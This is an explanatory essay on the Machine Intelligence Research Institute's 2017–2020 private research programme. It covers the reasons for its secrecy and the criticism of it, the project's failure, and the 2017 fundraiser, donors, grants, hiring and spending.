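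MIRI also needed time to invent a replacement for gradient descent, show that it worked on hard problems and persuade leading developers to adopt it, even though it might be slower and those developers might have rivals close behind. Soares wrote that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, most of the potential impact of MIRI's work would come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. The new directions therefore made most sense if AGI was further off. Someone who was sure that AGI built by gradient descent could not be aligned might still prefer them even if AGI was close, since they offered at least a small chance of success. But that requires great confidence in the claim about opacity, and MIRI published only a sketch of its reasons.

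### Why MIRI kept the work private

By late 2018 MIRI had made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety.

One reason was the fear of helping people build AGI sooner, which Soares explained by comparing interval arithmetic with probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer handles each number as a lower and an upper bound, so the square root of a number between 4 and 9 is between 2 and 3. This guarantees that errors are no larger than the user thinks, but it doesn't make any calculation faster. Soares thought MIRI should publish any alignment discoveries like that as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognise a cat on its own, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it, but it was central to how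 people discovered machine learning. A theory of alignment might also open up new ways to build AGI, and nobody could easily tell in advance whether it would.

Soares also said that secrecy helped people think. Researchers had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet checked. They reported thinking more freely at MIRI retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Soares also thought MIRI had better uses for the time it took to write papers, since the early results were of little use to anyone else. He compared them to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced them to a few equations.

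MIRI expected to pay for this in several ways:

- It would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers.
- Researchers elsewhere would not benefit from its insights as they came.
- It would get less useful feedback from outside.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.
- Keeping secrets would have social and practical costs.

Soares hoped to offset some of the damage to recruitment and wasn't very worried about slowing down other researchers. He didn't expect to reduce the other drawbacks. He acknowledged that the longer MIRI waited to share its results, the less time others would have to build on them, and the more likely it was that someone would waste effort rediscovering them.

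MIRI's fear that publishing would speed up AGI fits awkwardly with its need for haste. Soares accepted that if AGI was close, MIRI's theories had little time to influence how anyone built it, but that also made publishing them less dangerous. If AGI was far off, publishing was riskier but there was less hurry. Soares answered that MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines and that he didn't want a policy that was safe only if timelines were short. That is a fair answer for results that might be dangerous. For other results, secrecy is justified only if it helps researchers concentrate enough to outweigh the lost criticism, and his only evidence that it helped was what researchers said about their own thinking.

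### Criticism of the secrecy

The funder Open Philanthropy had found MIRI's work "especially difficult to evaluate" even when it was public. It arranged a review of five of MIRI's best results from 2015 and 2016, then recommended a $500,000 grant despite strong reservations about the research. Outsiders could not review the new work this way because it was not public, so donors had to rely on MIRI's earlier results, most of which were in mathematics, and on MIRI's own judgement.

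Taylor criticised the effects inside MIRI in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), recalling that MIRI became very secretive as its leaders' timelines shortened. (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, is a closely connected organisation that taught reasoning techniques.) She wrote that MIRI told researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on, because the answer might reveal that a secret project existed. They were supposed to talk to an executive instead, who could put people with similar projects in touch. She also said that people had discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive, arguing that serious discussion of the subject could make it come sooner. Still, she thought she had done some of her best research at MIRI and did not regret choosing it over Google or academia.

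Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that she had misunderstood some of their conversations. He said his own memory more or less matched that of another former researcher, who agreed that MIRI had grown more secretive but didn't recall any ban on knowing roughly what colleagues were doing. That researcher also thought the secrecy had less to do with timelines than with the race between DeepMind and OpenAI, in which any new advance would be used immediately. Taylor left in mid-2017, so her account covers only the early months of the secrecy, not the policy Soares described in 2018.

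Much of the argument that followed was about mental health. Taylor had a psychotic episode in October 2017, after she left, and linked it partly to an environment in which people encouraged her to think that a blog post could help destroy the world. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, blamed the breakdowns she described mainly on a separate group that was hostile to MIRI and encouraged drug use, though he said he lacked hard evidence for some points. Taylor replied in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021). Their dispute doesn't settle what the secrecy rules were. If Taylor remembered them correctly, though, MIRI had lost some criticism from its own staff as well as from outsiders.

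### The forecasts of public research

MIRI published forecasts and scores for its public research. In March 2017 Soares predicted how much progress it would make that year, on a scale from 1 to 5. *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gave the results and introduced new categories devised by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant. "Embedded world-models" is about how a system can model an environment that contains it. "Robust delegation" is about building capable agents that people can trust with a task, and includes most of the problems from three older categories.

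| Area | Forecast for 2017 | MIRI's later score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 |
| Embedded world-models | 2 | 2 |
| Robust delegation | 1 | 4 |
| Older category: Vingean reflection | 1 | 4 |
| Older category: error tolerance | 1 | 2 |
| Older category: value specification | 1 | 1 |

The large miss was in Vingean reflection, the study of how an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself. MIRI reported significant progress there on the "tiling" problem, which asks how an agent can justify building successors that reason as it does. Progress stayed low in the two categories that held most AAMLS work. Soares later said he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem while concentrating on the new directions. If this was the same result, the private work had at least one public benefit.

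The scores in two of the three new categories matched the forecasts exactly, but this is less impressive than it looks, because MIRI graded itself and each score depended on the largest single result in the area. MIRI also warned that the new categories could hide forecasting errors. For 2016, Soares had forecast 1 for Vingean reflection, 3 for error tolerance and 3 for value specification, and the scores were 4, 1 and 2. When MIRI merged the three, the forecast became 3 and the score became 4. The scores also excluded research that MIRI did not expect to publish soon, including most of the work it was hiring engineers to do.

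### How the work ended

In December 2019, MIRI was still optimistic (MIRI, 2019). Soares said progress that year had been "slower than expected" but steady, and that he felt less confused each week. As an example, he described realising that order theory, the mathematics of rankings and other orderings, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He was disappointed that so much time had gone into sorting out his own confusions, and he had expected exciting results sooner. But he thought the work was on a productive track and would produce such results before long. MIRI planned to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer who had joined the year before, was working on programming languages that would be both efficient and highly reliable.

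A year later, Soares wrote that the research he had been most excited about, the attempt to find foundations for alignable AI without gradient descent, had "largely failed" (MIRI, 2020). He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main focus. They had been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might come. Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the project and others turned to different experiments. Many of them, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory.

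Soares's sense of steady progress in 2019 turned out to be a poor guide to whether the project would succeed. He may really have become less confused and still been far from a usable method. But with so few concrete results and almost no outside readers, he had little to correct him if he was too hopeful.

Soares did not know why the project had failed. He suggested that MIRI might have carried it out badly, that the problem might be inherently too hard, or that the theory behind it might be flawed. Another team might succeed if MIRI had carried out a good idea badly, but would need much more time if the problem was too hard, and nobody should repeat the attempt if the theory was wrong. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need to see what MIRI built, which experiments failed and how the theory was supposed to work, but MIRI has published only general descriptions. Even the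 full record might not be enough, since Soares had access to it and was still uncertain.

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* describes his work with Soares on a separate project after the 2017 one. Kwa was frustrated by the lack of concrete problems, wanted short weekly meetings and thought someone on the team should have had more research experience. Similar complaints from people on the 2017 project would suggest poor execution, but Kwa's experience can't show that they would make them.

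MIRI later described 2017 to 2020 as an engineering-heavy phase followed by several years of reorienting. Its agent foundations research continued alongside the engineering project and for a few years after that project ended. In 2024 MIRI closed the agent foundations team too as part of its move towards policy, according to *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* by abramdemski (2024), one of its researchers.

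## The hiring plan, the funding targets and the donors

MIRI needed many more people for its engineering work. In December 2017 it estimated that hiring about ten engineers in two years would raise its spending from roughly $1.9 million in 2017 to $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. It called the figures highly uncertain, mainly because it didn't know how fast it could hire. It had already hired its first two engineers: Jesse Liptrap, who had worked at Google for four years, and Nick Tarleton, a former lead architect at a search startup.

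A year earlier MIRI had planned to stay smaller. It had seven technical research staff and a budget of about $1.75 million, and eventually wanted 13 to 17 researchers (MIRI, 2016). It meant to reach that size slowly, at a cost of $3 million to $4 million a year, and then hold steady. In 2017 it dropped that limit. It now thought its ability to use extra money was, to a first approximation, "linear in research personnel additions". It expected later hires to be about as useful as earlier ones because it didn't think it would run out of top-priority work for skilled people.

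That is plausible if the work divides into separate experiments that engineers can run in parallel. It is less plausible if everyone depends on the same few people for ideas, and only three people had come up with the new research directions. Since the claim is about people, extra money is useful only if MIRI can find someone to hire with it. MIRI accepted this, and said that if its funding grew tenfold, it would pay for job trials and wider recruiting. It said any money beyond what it could use to hire faster would probably go to new projects outside its existing programmes.

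### How MIRI arrived at its targets

MIRI wanted to start 2019 with enough money to run for 18 months. It had aimed for 12 in earlier years, but thought a larger organisation needed a longer runway. It assumed that about a third of the donations it received before 2019 would come during this fundraiser. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), the Effective Altruism Forum version of the post, specifies that these donations exclude Open Philanthropy's money. They also exclude large surprise gifts, which MIRI thought it unwise to count on.

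MIRI did not publish its calculation, but its figures are enough to reconstruct the middle target:

1. Eighteen months at $3.5 million a year costs $5.25 million.
2. MIRI's reserves and Open Philanthropy's next payment would already cover around nine months of 2019, or about $2.6 million.
3. That leaves about $2.6 million to raise.
4. A third of this is about $875,000, close to the actual target of $850,000.

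The same method can be run backwards to find the yearly budget that each target would support. The last column is a reconstruction too.

| Target | What MIRI said it would allow | Implied yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| $625,000 | Hiring as planned in 2018, but probably a slowdown or halt in 2019 | $3.0 million |
| $850,000 | The full two-year plan | $3.5 million |
| $1.25 million | Hiring about twice as fast, or paying higher salaries | $4.3 million |

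The last figure is slightly too high, since faster hiring in 2018 would have used some of the reserves. The other two fit MIRI's descriptions well.

Roughly two-thirds of the $850,000 middle target was for a longer runway. With MIRI's old 12-month standard, the target would have been about $290,000. The bigger safety margin made sense because an organisation that offers people permanent jobs has to be able to keep paying them after a bad year.

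### A few large gifts

MIRI raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors, twice its highest target. In one month it nearly filled the $2.6 million gap that it had expected to fill over thirteen months. Cryptocurrency, mainly Bitcoin and Ethereum, made up 66 per cent of the money.

The largest gift was $763,970 from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum. Christian Calderon gave $367,575, and the professional poker players Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley added $300,000 by matching other people's donations. These three sources provided 57 per cent of the total. The 42 donors who gave between $5,000 and $50,000 provided another 25 per cent, while the 75 who gave between $500 and $5,000 provided less than 5 per cent. Without the three largest sources, MIRI would have raised about $1.07 million, which would still have paid for the two-year plan.

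Giving over the whole year was nearly as concentrated. MIRI raised $5.85 million in 2017, and just over half came from Buterin, Open Philanthropy and an anonymous donor who gave $1.01 million in Ethereum in May. MIRI later said that 2017 looked like an outlier. Even without cryptocurrency donations, MIRI raised one and a half times as much as in 2016.

MIRI was right to leave windfalls out of its targets, because they are very hard to forecast. Suppose MIRI has a one-in-three chance each year of receiving a $1 million gift. That averages about $333,000 a year, but in any given year MIRI gets either the full million or nothing. Having hundreds of other donors doesn't make total income much steadier if they give only a small part of the money. Having several large donors doesn't help much either if they all become richer or poorer with the price of Ethereum.

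The next two fundraisers brought in much less, with about $950,000 in 2018 and $601,120 in 2019, when the goal was $1 million. According to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*, one to four large donors strongly affect the total each year, and many of them give only once or occasionally. In 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000. This explains only part of the fall, because the 2017 fundraiser raised about $970,000 even without its gifts of $100,000 or more.

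MIRI suggested several other causes but did not know how much each had mattered. Ethereum was worth much less than in December 2017, and some donors said they were waiting for a better price. Some disliked the policy of keeping research private, or felt they could no longer compare MIRI with other places to give. MIRI had also often told supporters that money was more useful now than later, so some may have given in 2017 or 2018 what they would otherwise have given in 2019.

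MIRI's income has stayed erratic since then. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* list revenue of $25.6 million in 2021 and $1.9 million in 2022. In December 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, which raised $3.4 million and replaced the 2017 fundraiser as its largest, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Soon afterwards, two donors gave a total of $12.9 million, including $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

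### The case for and against giving

Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest funder in 2017, doubted the value of MIRI's research but awarded it $3.75 million over three years that autumn. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the yearly $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and MIRI had to be able to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoids providing more than half of an organisation's money, to keep it from depending too heavily on one funder.

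Open Philanthropy had given only $500,000 the year before. It increased its support largely because of a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for dealing with logical uncertainty. The reviewer was a highly regarded machine learning researcher, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement of MIRI. Its advisers' combined views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it concluded that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, partly because the research was so different from other AI safety work.

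This is a reasonable argument for including MIRI among many bets. It supports the growth plan less strongly, because most of the new staff would be engineers working on something else.

Earlier in 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, had expressed doubts about the part of agent foundations that aims at a complete and principled description of reasoning. He estimated a chance of about 20 per cent that a mature version would significantly help researchers build aligned AI if they did relatively little other alignment research. Allowing for that other research, he lowered the chance that it would be very helpful to around 10 per cent.

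Dewey knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of this kind had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. He thought MIRI's was especially unlikely to apply if advanced AI came soon, because such AI would probably resemble existing machine learning. In his view, MIRI's shorter timelines therefore weakened the case for its older research. He also thought MIRI's work would have won over more AI researchers if it were promising. He saw more hope in training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

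But Dewey was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant step forward in philosophy, even though few professional philosophers had taken it up, so a lack of outside interest was not conclusive. He also raised his estimate because he respected the judgement of MIRI's researchers, who were much more optimistic than he was. A 10 per cent chance can justify a large grant if enough depends on the outcome. However, Dewey's estimate doesn't apply to the engineering project.

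That December, Open Philanthropy staff suggested places for individual donors to give, warning that these were not outright recommendations. Dewey listed MIRI, and his colleague Nick Beckstead suggested either MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute. Beckstead said he had become more impressed with their records, including their ability to attract talented people, but he preferred that unsure donors let someone better informed decide.

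A reviewer writing as Larks compared what each AI safety organisation produced in 2017 with what it spent. Larks thought MIRI had something of a down year, counting only finished papers. Including the technical posts on its research forum might suggest that its work was speeding up. Larks regarded MIRI as a "long-shot bet" that MIRI's own view of the strategic landscape was correct, and as basically irreplaceable if it was. However, MIRI's work had become significantly harder for outsiders to judge, and MIRI had produced no major paper like the previous year's on logical induction.

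Larks also considered whether Open Philanthropy's plan to fund half of MIRI's budget effectively doubled every other donation, but saw problems with the idea. A donor might claim credit for bringing in Open Philanthropy's dollar while Open Philanthropy claimed credit for bringing in the donor's, but they can't both be right. Larks made significant donations to MIRI and to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which had been productive on about $117,000 a year, and published the decision in a simple cipher so that readers could reach their own conclusions first.

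MIRI had suggested that long-time supporters consider other projects that year, since its reserves were stronger. But it added that it knew of no better use for an extra dollar than giving it to MIRI, and that donations would affect how fast it grew. By 27 December it had passed its top target, so anyone who gave after that was funding growth beyond its fastest published plan.

### What the money bought

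| | Plan in December 2017 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff added after one year | No separate goal | 2 |
| Research staff added after two years | About 10 | 8, with a ninth due in February 2020 |
| Spending in 2017 | Roughly $1.9 million | Just below $2.1 million |
| Spending in 2018 | $2.8 million | About $3.5 million by MIRI's first estimate, later just over $3.75 million |
| Spending in 2019 | $3.5 million | About $6 million |

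The 2017 figure in the plan was an estimate made before the year ended. In April MIRI expected to spend $2.1 million to $2.5 million that year, but more researchers left than it had budgeted for.

Hiring started slowly. After a year, MIRI had two more research staff and still considered a total of ten achievable, though ambitious (MIRI, 2018). It had three by the end of 2018, including Edward Kmett, and expected six to eight by the end of 2019 (MIRI, *2018 in review*, 2019). It reached the top of that range. The ninth hire would bring the research team to 20, including one person on a six-month trial, above its old ceiling of 17 (MIRI, 2019).

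MIRI had said $1.25 million would let it hire about twice as fast. It raised double that and still hired slightly fewer people than its ordinary plan called for, so money can't have been the main limit. Finding suitable people took time. In February 2018 MIRI ran the first of its workshops for computer scientists, which became its usual source of new staff. Each lasted four and a half days, with all expenses paid, and participants discussed AI risk and the research at MIRI and other groups. Of the 2018 participants, one joined MIRI full-time, four became interns and about ten others had good prospects of joining within a year.

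This also helps explain why spending ran ahead of hiring. MIRI spent about $950,000 more in 2018 than it had planned, and much of the extra went on recruiting people who had not yet joined. It paid for eight workshops and for nine research interns, who added about $170,000. Another $300,000 or so went on a new office. MIRI had to start renting it two months before moving in, and the open layout needed renovation. MIRI also raised the pay of some existing staff, who had been earning well below market rates.

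MIRI could have put off some of this if donors had given less. It said the unexpected money had let it recruit more widely and choose an office based more on suitability than price, and it thought the extra spending had been very valuable. Its evidence was mostly the number of promising candidates, because it had hired few of them yet. MIRI admitted that its 2019 budget forecast didn't account for its tendency to spend more when it raised more. It predicted spending of $4.4 million to $5.5 million and spent about $6 million.

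Salaries rose from about $1.2 million in 2017 to $3.2 million in 2019, according to the filings on ProPublica, which accounts for roughly half of the growth in total spending. Bourgon, the chief operating officer, attributed most of the growth to a doubling of the staff, which had reached 30 people and included operations as well as research. MIRI had also become more willing to pay market salaries for senior engineers. Kmett earned $428,513 in 2019, more than Yudkowsky and Soares combined.

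MIRI originally planned to add ten researchers and raise its budget by $1.6 million, or $160,000 per additional researcher. Its yearly spending actually rose by about $3.9 million while the research team grew by eight, or nearly $490,000 per additional researcher. The comparison is crude because the money also paid for operations staff, raises and workshops that sent people to other organisations. But a larger research team needed much of this support, and the 2017 budget had included too little for it.

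In 2019 MIRI spent about $1.3 million more than it took in. It could afford to because it began 2020 with enough cash for about 14 to 17 months, less than the 18 months it had aimed for in 2017. Open Philanthropy had meanwhile granted it another $2.65 million over two years, although its view of the arguments for and against supporting MIRI had hardly changed.
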